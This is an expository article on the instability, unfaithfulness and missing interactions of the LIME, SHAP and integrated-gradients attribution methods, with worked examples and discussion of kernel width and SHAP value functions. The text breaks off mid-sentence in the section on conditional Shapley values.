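# Instability, unfaithfulness and missing interactions in LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients

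## How LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients divide a prediction among features

LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients explain individual predictions of a trained machine-learning model. Each method takes one case (a patient's record, a loan application, a photograph) and gives every feature a number, called its attribution, which represents the feature's share of the prediction. Readers usually take a large positive attribution to mean that the feature did much to raise the model's output, a negative one to mean that it lowered the output, and one near zero to mean that it hardly mattered. Critics object that attributions can change when nothing relevant has changed, that they can misrepresent how the model behaves, and that one number per feature hides effects that features have only in combination. How serious these objections are depends a good deal on what the numbers represent and how they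 are computed.

The intended readers of these explanations vary. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a doctor whose software predicts flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, the absence of fatigue counts against it, and the doctor uses this list to decide whether to believe the software. They also tested LIME on crowd workers with no training in machine learning, who used its word lists to identify words that a text classifier should have ignored. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who proposed integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, intended it for developers and for retina specialists reviewing a network's grading of eye scans. The audience has since grown, and Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, list clinical trials,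 alerts in intensive care, cancer diagnosis and chemical binding among the uses of SHAP and integrated gradients.

A model with two features is enough to work all three methods by hand. Suppose that it estimates the probability that a borrower will default. Feature $a$ is 1 if the borrower has missed a payment and 0 if not; feature $b$ is 1 if the borrower has large debts and 0 if not. The model is

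$$f(a,b) = 0.2 + 0.3a + 0.1b + 0.2ab.$$

The model predicts 0.2 for a borrower with neither the missed payment nor the debts, 0.5 for one with only the missed payment, 0.3 for one with only the debts, and 0.8 for one with both. Let the explained input, the case whose prediction needs explaining, be the borrower with both, and let the reference be the borrower with neither. The difference of 0.6 must then be divided between the two features. The missed payment alone adds 0.3 and the debts alone add 0.1. The remaining 0.2 is added only when both are present, and a method that returns two numbers has to include it in one or both of them.

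### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), by Ribeiro and colleagues, treats the model as a black box and uses only its outputs. It approximates the model near the explained input with a linear model that a person can read, called the surrogate. The surrogate's coefficients are the attributions.

1. Rewrite the explained input as a row of ones, one for each part that a person would recognise, such as a word in a text or a patch of similar pixels in an image.
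2. Make several thousand altered copies by switching randomly chosen parts to zero (deleting the word, greying out the patch), and run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the explained input.
4. Fit a linear function of the zeros and ones to the model's outputs, letting the close copies count for more and allowing at most $K$ non-zero coefficients.

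In symbols, write $x$ for the explained input, $z$ for an altered copy and $z'$ for that copy's row of zeros and ones. The surrogate $g$ minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The first term is a weighted squared error. The second, $\Omega$, rules out surrogates with more than $K$ coefficients. For the distance $D$, Ribeiro and colleagues use cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images. The constant $\sigma$ is the neighbourhood width, which sets how far a copy can be from the explained input and still count.

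For tabular data, the LIME software samples feature values from bins instead of deleting words. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default procedure. The software divides each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles of a data set that the user supplies. To make a sample, it picks a random bin for each feature independently and draws a value from that bin. The surrogate receives a 1 for each feature whose sampled value is in the same bin as the explained input, and a 0 for each of the others. The sample's weight depends on the number of 0s. By default, the software draws 5,000 samples and sets the neighbourhood width to $\sqrt{0.75d}$ for $d$ features. Each attribution therefore applies to a condition such as "feature 3 lies between 1.5 and 7.8", and two inputs in the same set of bins get the same explanation apart from sampling noise.

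The borrower model has only four possible copies, so we don't need to sample. We start by giving all four equal weight. Going from $a=0$ to $a=1$ raises the output by 0.3 when $b=0$ and by 0.5 when $b=1$, and the least-squares slope for $a$ is the average, 0.4. For $b$ the two increases are 0.1 and 0.3, so the slope is 0.2. The best intercept is 0.15. At the explained input the surrogate then predicts $0.15+0.4+0.2=0.75$, while the model gives 0.8. No intercept and slopes can match the model on all four copies, because the effect of $a$ depends on $b$ and the surrogate has no interaction term.

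Equal weights ignore how close each sample is to the explained input, which is the "local" part of LIME. If the weight halves for each feature that differs from the explained input, the slopes become 0.43 and 0.23, and the surrogate predicts 0.78. As the neighbourhood narrows further, the slopes approach 0.5 and 0.3, which are the drops in output from removing one feature while the other stays. These changes come only from the neighbourhood width, since the model and the borrower stay the same.

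### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a prediction among features using a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing a payoff that players earn together by giving each player the average of what that player adds. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already explained single predictions in the same way, according to Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

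Two terms carry the definition. A coalition $S$ is a set of features that keep their actual values while the others count as absent. A value function $v$ is a rule that says what the model outputs for each coalition. With $M$ features in a set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the coalition $S$. If we switch the features on one at a time in a random order, the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So the Shapley value is the average change in output when $i$ is switched on, taken over all orders.

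Two features can be added in two orders. If the missed payment ($a$) is added first, it raises the output from 0.2 to 0.5, and the debts ($b$) then raise it to 0.8. If the debts are added first, they raise the output by 0.1, and the missed payment then raises it by 0.5. The average contribution is $(0.3+0.5)/2=0.4$ for $a$ and $(0.3+0.1)/2=0.2$ for $b$. The feature added second always gets the joint effect of 0.2, so averaging over both orders gives each feature half of it.

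For this borrower, 0 means that the mark is missing, but no value of age or blood pressure means that the feature is absent. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output given only the features in $S$. One common way to estimate it is to draw the absent values from background data, a set of other cases. Different ways of filling in these values can give different Shapley values. For a linear model with independent features, the attribution of feature $i$ is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average.

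For most other models the obstacle is cost. $M$ features form $2^M$ coalitions, which passes a million at $M=20$, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of exact calculation at about that point. KernelSHAP, the estimator that Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets around this by turning the problem into a regression of the kind that LIME already solves. It drops LIME's penalty and replaces LIME's proximity weights with

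$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features present. Lundberg and Lee prove that a linear fit to all coalitions with these weights returns the Shapley values exactly. LIME's own weights, which its inventors chose by judgement, do not. In practice KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of coalitions, and its answer is an estimate.

The weights favour very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, a coalition of one or of nine weighs 0.1, and a coalition of five about 0.0014. For the empty coalition and the full one the formula divides by zero, and the weight is infinite. KernelSHAP handles these two as constraints, so that the surrogate must match the model exactly at both ends. In the borrower example that leaves only the two mixed corners to fit, with equal weight, and the best split of 0.6 is again 0.4 and 0.2. The slopes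 coincide with those of the equally weighted fit, but the errors fall in other places:

| Borrower | Model | Equally weighted linear fit | KernelSHAP surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mark | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Missed payment only | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Large debts only | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Both marks | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The equally weighted fit is off by 0.05 in all four cases. KernelSHAP is exact for the explained input and the reference, but off by 0.1 for each of the two borrowers in between.

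*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presents *TreeSHAP*, a shortcut for models built from decision trees. TreeSHAP goes down each tree and tracks the proportion of all coalitions that would end up in each leaf, so it doesn't have to list the coalitions one by one. Its running time grows as $TLD^2$ for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$. For a thousand trees with 64 leaves and depth 6, that product is about 2.3 million, whereas 50 features have roughly $10^{15}$ coalitions. TreeSHAP also doesn't sample coalitions at random, which removes one reason an explanation might change between runs.

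### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients needs more access to the model than the other two methods because it uses gradients, so it works chiefly on neural networks. The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature moves slightly. People read linear models by multiplying this rate by the feature's value, but Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-feature network to show that this can fail for neural networks. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x=2$, $x$ is the only possible cause of the rise from 0, but the gradient there is zero, so the attribution is also zero.

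Their remedy is to collect gradients along the whole way. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a reference input that should represent the absence of any signal; they suggest a black image for vision models and a vector of zeros for text. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the explained input and accumulates each feature's gradient:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

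The path is at the baseline when $\alpha=0$ and at the explained input when $\alpha=1$. For the one-feature network, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the feature's change of 2 gives $2\times 0.5=1$, the whole change in the output.

For the borrower, the path runs through the points $a=b=\alpha$. The gradient for $a$ is $0.3+0.2b$, which along the path is $0.3+0.2\alpha$ and averages 0.4. The gradient for $b$ is $0.1+0.2a$, which averages 0.2. These averages equal the Shapley values, but integrated gradients computes them using fractional inputs, such as half a missed payment, and doesn't use the two mixed corners, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, on which the Shapley values depend.

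A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points. With ten points, counted as Sundararajan and colleagues count them, the borrower's attributions are 0.41 and 0.21, which add up to 0.62 instead of 0.60. With a hundred points, the total is 0.602. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise developers to check the total and add points if it is off.

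Integrated gradients agrees with Shapley values here because the features in this model only add and multiply. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the two methods disagree on $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and an input of $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$. Since $x_1$ is the smaller of the two all along the straight path, only $x_1$ has a gradient, and integrated gradients gives it the entire output of 1. The Shapley value gives each feature a half, because neither raises the output without the other. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", which seems right. The choice of baseline matters at least as much. Sarpong and Commey show that for the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, a baseline of $(0,0)$ gives each feature a half, while a baseline of $(1,0)$ gives the second feature everything. In the borrower example, a baseline that already included the missed payment would give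 that feature nothing and the debts 0.3.

### Completeness, linearity and unused features

The case for SHAP and integrated gradients rests heavily on general properties that their attributions have for every model. Sundararajan and colleagues report that when they tried to evaluate attributions by experiment, they could not tell whether a strange result came from the altered data, the model or the attribution method. So they listed properties that a good method ought to have and looked for a method that had them.

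*Completeness* means that the attributions sum to the prediction minus the reference output, which is the model's output at the baseline or, for SHAP, its average output over the background data. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. It is useful to someone who must account for the whole of an insurance premium. *Linearity* means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Bilodeau and colleagues use a narrower version, which applies only to models without interactions and requires each feature to get the attribution it would get if its own part of the model stood alone. The remaining property is that a feature gets zero attribution if the model does not depend on it.

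Integrated gradients has all three properties, apart from the small error from approximating the integral with a sum. Shapley values have them too, but the rule about unused features applies to the value function $v$. A feature gets zero if it never changes $v$, so a feature that the model ignores can still get a nonzero value if the way absent features are filled in lets it change $v$. KernelSHAP keeps completeness even when it samples few coalitions, because it constrains the total. Sampling error then affects how the total is split among features, which checking the total does not detect.

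LIME does not guarantee that the borrower's slopes sum to 0.6. They did under equal weights, but they sum to 0.67 when the weights halve at each step. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that tabular LIME comes close to satisfying the other two properties. With many samples, its attributions are linear in the model, and unused features get zero apart from sampling noise. Their proof covers the version that does not limit the number of coefficients. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the concern that LIME can give zero to a feature that is solely responsible for the prediction. In the one-feature network, this can happen if every sample lies on the flat part of the curve.

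Defenders of SHAP and integrated gradients can also cite uniqueness theorems. Lundberg and Lee show that, once the value function is fixed, only the Shapley value satisfies completeness, assigns zero to missing features, and is consistent, meaning that a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes as much or more in every coalition. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that integrated gradients was similarly unique among methods that follow a path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers had found counterexamples to this claim, and gives four sets of properties that do single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. These theorems help rule out methods, but users still have to choose the value function or baseline and find out whether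 the remaining formula answers their particular question about a model.

### Stability, faithfulness and interaction

*Stability* means that attributions stay nearly the same when only something irrelevant changes. A claim of stability should specify whether that is the random seed, the input, the encoding of the data or the trained model. LIME and KernelSHAP draw random samples, so their attributions can change with the seed, while integrated gradients with a fixed baseline has no random step and avoids this problem. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" and credit the proximity weights. For small changes to the input, Sarpong and Commey state the usual condition, that the distance between two explanations must never exceed a constant times the distance between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues require another kind of stability, called implementation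 invariance, which means that two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions, even if their internal structures differ.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an attribution accurately describes the model's behaviour, and it too needs a stated question or test. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local faithfulness, which means that the explanation matches the model's behaviour near the explained input. They tested LIME on book and DVD reviews, using classifiers simple enough to inspect. These classifiers used at most ten words for any prediction, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is decent evidence that LIME can identify the right features in such models, but weaker evidence that the sizes of its attributions are right.

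Whether a Shapley value is faithful depends on the question it is used to answer. In the borrower example, the missed payment adds 0.4 to the risk on average over the two orders in which the features can be added, and the Shapley value is perfectly faithful to that average. If the missed payment were removed and the debts stayed, this borrower's risk would fall by 0.5, so a reader who took the Shapley value as the size of that drop would be wrong.

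The gap comes from an *interaction*, the part of a prediction that arises because the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. For two features, one can compute it from the predictions at the four corners: $0.8-0.5-0.3+0.2=0.2$, the coefficient of $ab$. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, say in their conclusion that they have not addressed interactions, and Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, list them as future work. Later researchers devised interaction indices, which assign numbers to pairs or larger groups of features as well as to single ones.

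A method can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. A program that always returned 0.1 for this borrower's missed payment and 0.5 for the debts would be perfectly stable. It would also pass the completeness check, because its numbers sum to 0.6, but it would be wrong about which feature matters more. LIME with very few samples can have the opposite problem, giving attributions that vary from run to run around sensible values.

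An attribution can also be stable and seem reasonable to people without revealing an interaction. Lundberg and Lee asked crowd workers to divide up a sickness score that is 5 when a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 when the patient has neither. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley value of each is $(5-3)/2=1$, and SHAP matched the workers' answers much better than the other methods did. Fever thus gets a modest positive attribution, even though removing this patient's fever would raise the score from 2 to 5.

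## What the mathematics of LIME says about its coefficients

Three papers show that, as the number of random samples grows, the coefficients of LIME's surrogate model approach fixed values that can be written down. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) covers linear models and a simplified LIME for tables. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, also by Garreau and von Luxburg, covers the default software and any model with bounded outputs. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) covers text.

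### The limit formula

The formula is simplest when the neighbourhood is so wide that all samples have equal weight. If LIME divides each feature into $p$ bins, the coefficient of feature $j$ approaches

$$\beta_j=\frac{p}{p-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x)\mid b_j=b_j^{*}\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

The last term is the model's average output over all samples. The term before it is the average over samples whose bin for feature $j$, $b_j$, matches the explained input's bin, $b_j^{*}$. The overall average also includes these samples, and the factor $p/(p-1)$ corrects for that. The coefficient is therefore the average output inside the explained input's bin minus the average output outside it.

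Suppose a model's average outputs over four bins of blood pressure are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and the patient is in the top bin. The overall average is 0.3, so the coefficient is $\tfrac{4}{3}(0.6-0.3)=0.4$. This equals the top bin's average, 0.6, minus the average of the other three bins, 0.2.

At narrower widths, the general formula rearranges to the same difference, but between weighted averages. In the borrower model, when the weights halved for each differing feature, the weighted average output was 0.70 with the missed payment and 0.27 without it. The difference, 0.43, is LIME's slope.

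Sampling noise is the gap between one run's coefficients and these limits. The bound on this noise in *Explaining the Explainer* shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. But the limits depend on the neighbourhood width, the number of bins and the bin boundaries, however many samples are drawn. Rerunning LIME with a new random seed therefore checks only for sampling noise.

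The later theorems also give the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy, but these numbers are too large to be useful in practice. For ten features, four bins and outputs between 0 and 1, the tabular proof requires more than $10^{16}$ samples, while the software draws 5,000. The bound for text contains the factor $e^{10/\nu^2}$, where $\nu$ is the neighbourhood width, and at LIME's default of 0.25 this factor alone exceeds $10^{69}$. Garreau and von Luxburg's comparison of the formulas with the software is a better reason to trust them at ordinary sample sizes. On linear models with ten and twenty features, a hundred runs of 5,000 samples gave coefficients centred on the predicted values.

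### Unused features and linear models

LIME's good properties follow from the difference between the two averages. A feature the model doesn't use gets a coefficient of zero because LIME samples features independently, so the average output is the same inside and outside that feature's bin. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, the contributions of the other features cancel in the subtraction, and each coefficient depends only on its own feature's function. Small changes to the model's output also change the coefficients only slightly. If the outputs of two models never differ by more than 0.01, each average differs by at most 0.01, so each coefficient differs by at most 0.02.

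For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a feature is the model's own coefficient times the difference between the feature's mean in the explained input's bin and its mean over the other bins. The neighbourhood width cancels out. For linear models of text, Mardaoui and Garreau find that a word's attribution is approximately the model's coefficient times the word's TF-IDF score, which is high for words that are frequent in the document and rare in others. They also prove that for simple decision trees, LIME gives large coefficients to the words that decide the prediction.

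These models are simple enough to interpret without LIME, so explaining them correctly is a minimum requirement. Garreau and von Luxburg argue that if a method failed on a linear model, there would be no reason to trust it on a deep network. LIME picks out the right features in these models, but the sizes of its coefficients are less dependable.

### What the default bins do

Binning can remove a feature from the explanation even when the model is linear. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, and its value in the explained input is 1. With LIME's default of four bins, 1 lies in the bin from 0 to 5, which has a mean of 2.5. The other bins have means of −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5, which average −0.83. The difference is 3.33, so LIME's attribution is 3.33 times the model's coefficient. With five bins, 1 lies in the central bin, from −2 to 2. The feature's mean is 0 both in this bin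 and across the other four, so the attribution is zero however large the model's coefficient is.

Garreau and von Luxburg increased the number of bins from four to five for a linear model with ten features, and every coefficient became nearly zero. They consider this a defect, and for most readers it is. Zero is correct if the question is whether being in the middle fifth of a feature's range raises the output compared with being elsewhere. But it misleads a reader who wants to know whether the output would change if the feature moved.

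The attributions also jump at the edges of the bins. With four bins, moving the feature from 0.1 to −0.1 changes the multiplier from 3.33 to −3.33, while moving it from 0.1 to 4.9 doesn't change the multiplier. SHAP's multiplier is the feature's distance from its average, which would be 0.1, −0.1 and 4.9 at these three values.

Another problem is that LIME weights a sample by how many of its bins differ from the explained input's, regardless of how far apart those bins are. For example, a model with two features, each in four bins, might output 1 in one cell of the grid and 0 in the other fifteen. For an input in that cell, LIME at its default width gives each feature a coefficient of 0.32. For an input in the same column but three rows away, where the output is 0 in all the neighbouring cells, the feature that defines the column still gets 0.23. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same artefact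 in a decision tree they trained on a single bump. They expect it to be less visible when there are many features, because such alignments are rarer, and suggest a distance that uses the actual feature values. Users can also ask for more bins or turn binning off.

### How the neighbourhood width changes the answer

Turning off the binning leaves the neighbourhood width, and a model with one feature is enough to show its effect. Take $f(x)=x^3-3x$ and explain its output at $x=0$, where the gradient is −3. Draw samples from a normal distribution centred on 0 with standard deviation $s$, and fit a straight line by least squares. Since the average of $x^4$ under this distribution is $3s^4$, the slope is

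$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x f(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}=\frac{3s^4-3s^2}{s^2}=3s^2-3.$$

The table also gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output that the line accounts for.

| Standard deviation $s$ | Fitted slope | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.25 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.46 |

These values contain no sampling noise. The function falls between −1 and 1 and rises outside that range, so a narrow neighbourhood covers mostly the falling part, while a wide one also includes the steep rise on both sides. At $s=1$ the fall and the rise cancel, and the model's only feature gets an attribution of zero. LIME would get the same slopes if it drew samples from a wider normal distribution around 0 and used its proximity weights to shrink the neighbourhood to $s$.

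*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) shows that a linear fit to normally distributed samples around an input is equivalent to SmoothGrad, a method that averages the model's gradient over noisy copies of the input. The gradient here is $3x^2-3$, and its average is indeed $3s^2-3$. Each slope in the table is therefore a correct average gradient over its region, which the user picks by setting the width.

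The same thing happens in trained models. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a smooth nonlinear model on wine data and found that one feature's coefficient changed sign as they varied the width. In a text example, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, which is not far below the default of 0.25. *Explaining the Explainer* gives an example with a linear model, $10x_1-10x_2$. At a width of 1, LIME gave the two features coefficients of 11.4 and −4.1, although the model is equally steep in both, and at 0.53 it gave the second feature a coefficient of zero. This example depends on the simplified sampling and weights of the first analysis. In the default software, changing the width cannot distort a linear model's coefficients in this way.

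LIME's default width for tables gives a neighbourhood that is hardly local. The software weights a sample by $\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$, where $\nu$ is the width and $k$ is the number of features whose bins differ from the explained input's. At the default width of $\sqrt{0.75d}$, a sample that differs in all $d$ features has a weight of $e^{-2/3}$, or 0.51, so the most distant samples count about half as much as those that match the explained input in every feature's bin. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives the default as $0.75\sqrt{d}$, which is slightly narrower, and still describes it as too large to be truly local. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths because the coefficients are stable there. At those widths, however, the coefficients mostly describe the model's average behaviour over the whole table, whereas LIME is meant to explain a single prediction.

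### Why a very narrow neighbourhood can return all zeros

Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *S-LIME* that making the width very small often gives an empty explanation instead of recovering the gradient. They used LIME without binning to explain a random forest's prediction for one wine. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. At widths of 0.75 and 100, LIME returned an explanation, but the feature rankings differed between these two widths.

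LIME draws its samples first, then uses the kernel width to weight them. When the width is tiny, nearly all of the weight falls on the input being explained. The regression effectively has a single data point, which a constant fits perfectly. The default software also adds a ridge penalty that grows with the squared size of the coefficients, so the best fit under the penalty sets them all to zero.

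Tan and colleagues calculate the weights for an image with 20 regions at LIME's default image width of 0.25. A copy with one region greyed out has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and one with half the regions greyed out about $10^{-70}$. LIME switches each region off with probability one half, so only about two copies in 100,000 have at most one region missing. With so little total weight, the penalty outweighs the data. In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) argue that the penalty is unnecessary here, because it is meant for noisy data and a model's outputs contain no noise. Garreau and von Luxburg also report that the coefficients approach zero as the width shrinks. The penalty must be at least part of the reason, since their formula without it gives a linear model the same coefficients at every width.

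In S-LIME, Gaudel and colleagues deal with this by drawing samples close to the explained input and weighting them equally. For an image, S-LIME fades a region part of the way towards black instead of switching it off. As the width shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient, which for the cubic is −3. S-LIME requires inputs that can vary continuously, so it does not work for text. It also helps little with decision trees and random forests. Their output is constant over small regions, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and S-LIME correctly returns zeros, which Gaudel and colleagues concede are useless.

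GLIME also moves the weighting into the sampling. One version has the same limit as LIME but reaches it with far fewer samples, so its coefficients are less noisy but still depend on the width. It doesn't help when the width is much too narrow, either. At a width of 0.25, it keeps each region with a probability of about 0.9999999, so with 20 regions only about one copy in 440,000 would differ from the original image. Another version samples from a normal distribution around the input, whose width the user still has to choose.

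### Methods for choosing the width

OptiLIME automates the choice of width. On a toy model with one feature, Visani and colleagues found that as the width grew, repeated runs agreed more closely but the line fitted less well. OptiLIME therefore lets the user set a target for $R^2$ and searches for the largest width that meets it. With a target of 0.9 on the cubic, this would give a standard deviation of 0.54 and a slope of −2.13, which describes the function near zero reasonably well.

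A target of 0.5 is more awkward because two widths meet it. The cubic's $R^2$ falls to zero at $s=1$ and then rises again, so it equals 0.5 at $s=0.74$, where the slope is −1.35, and at $s=2.33$, where the slope is 13.3. OptiLIME's search treats both as perfect solutions because it is built on the assumption that a wider neighbourhood always means a worse fit. The cubic is contrived, but Gaudel and colleagues also observed in their wine example that $R^2$ need not consistently rise or fall as the width changes.

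Choosing a separate width for each case makes the cases harder to compare. Visani and colleagues applied OptiLIME to a mortality risk model they had trained on health records. One more year of age added 3.56 points to the risk score of a 65-year-old and 0.79 to that of a 49-year-old. Age may well matter more to the model at 65, but some of the difference could come from the somewhat wider neighbourhood that OptiLIME picked for the older person.

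Using the same width for every explanation is not obviously better. For three inputs to the same neural network, Gaudel and colleagues found best-fitting widths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, a 200-fold range. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a more flexible one, and reports 64.8% less error than LIME on average across six widths. This surrogate describes a given neighbourhood more accurately, but the user still has to choose the neighbourhood's width.

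Recent work has not settled how to choose the kernel width. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey, lists OptiLIME among several methods that adapt the width or the weights automatically, while *Green LIME* (2025) says that what counts as a reasonable width is still under discussion. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) fixes the width at 0.1. *Regional Explanations* (2026) shows that a slight change of width can alter LIME's coefficients considerably on a data set of German loan applicants, and points out that in practice nobody knows the true local importance, which would be needed to tune the width.

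That last difficulty looks hard to engineer away, because an algorithm can maximise fit or stability, but neither determines how large a change in the input the reader cares about. Sarpong and Commey treat locality as a modelling assumption about which altered inputs should represent nearby alternatives. Sometimes the reader's question implies a scale. A doctor considering a drug that lowers blood pressure by about ten points can reasonably ask for the model's average slope over a range of that size. A loan applicant who asks why the bank refused her gives no such scale, and two equally defensible widths may give opposite answers about whether her income counted for or against her.

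## How SHAP treats absent features, and the counterexamples to Shapley values

The uniqueness theorem for Shapley values takes the value function as given. This is reasonable in game theory, because a group of firms earns some actual amount when one of its members stays out. A trained model has no defined output for a subset of its features, so the Shapley values depend on how the analyst fills in the absent ones. Two analysts can therefore compute exact Shapley values for the same prediction and disagree about which feature mattered most.

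### Marginal, conditional and causal value functions

Let $x_S$ be the explained input's values for the features in coalition $S$. Let $X$ be a case drawn at random from the data, and $X_{\bar S}$ its values for the absent features. Researchers have proposed three main value functions:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$
$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],$$
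$$v_{\text{causal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

Suppose a model predicts risk from age and blood pressure, and the coalition contains only a high blood pressure. The marginal choice combines that blood pressure with the ages of all patients in the data. The conditional choice uses only the ages of patients with that blood pressure, who tend to be older. The causal choice uses the ages people would have if their blood pressure were set to that value. Since high blood pressure doesn't make anyone older, these are again the ages of all patients. But if the coalition contains only an age of 80, the causal choice uses the higher blood pressures that ageing causes.

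Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call the marginal choice "interventional" and the conditional choice "observational". The name "interventional" is confusing because the causal choice also involves an intervention. The marginal choice changes the model's inputs, whereas the causal choice represents a hypothetical intervention on the patient.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the conditional choice, but they approximated it with the marginal one, which is easier to compute, by assuming that the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey point out that independence makes the two agree in general.

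### Two features that are always equal

A small example with two binary features shows how far apart the answers can be. The features are always equal, like two database columns that hold the same information, and both are 1 in half of all cases. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, and the explained input is $(1,1)$.

| Features in the coalition | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
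| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when $x_2$ is known and $x_1$ is absent. The marginal choice then draws $x_1$ from all cases, which gives an average of 1/2. The conditional choice draws it only from cases where $x_2=1$, and $x_1$ is also 1 in all of those.

Under the marginal choice, $x_1$ raises the output by 1/2 whether it joins first or second, so it gets 1/2 and the other feature gets 0. Under the conditional choice, whichever feature joins first raises the output by 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/4, even though the model uses only $x_1$.

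*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses this example to argue for the marginal choice. It separates a person's true features from the numbers fed into the program. Only those numbers cause the output. Fixing one of them by hand doesn't change the person, so the other numbers keep their usual joint distribution. Averaging over that distribution gives the marginal value function. The argument requires no knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world.

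The rule about unused features allows the conditional result, because $x_2$ changes the value function from 1/2 to 1. Janzing and colleagues reply that users care about whether $f$ depends on the feature. They credit Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) with an earlier version of this point. Chen and colleagues report that Sundararajan and Najmi proposed the Dummy axiom, which requires zero attribution for any feature that $f$ itself ignores.

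Sundararajan and Najmi raised another objection, which applies to both the marginal and conditional choices. In their example, which Janzing and colleagues retell, the model adds two independent features that each equal 1 or 2, and the explained input is $(2,2)$. If the features equal 2 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, their attributions are $1-p$ and $1-q$, so two features with the same value and the same role in the model can get different attributions. A fixed baseline of $(1,1)$ would give each feature 1. Janzing and colleagues don't consider the difference a defect, because a value further from its average contributes more to an output that is far from its average. That seems right, since SHAP divides the output's distance from its average among the features.

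### The case for the conditional choice

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) take the opposite view in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They warn that assuming that features are independent may give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model, and they extend KernelSHAP to handle dependent features.

A linear example from Chen and colleagues makes the disagreement concrete. The model is $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$, each feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the explained input is $(1,1,1)$. The marginal attributions are 1, 2 and 3, whatever the correlations. If the features follow a normal distribution and only $x_2$ and $x_3$ are correlated, with correlation $\rho$, the conditional attributions work out as

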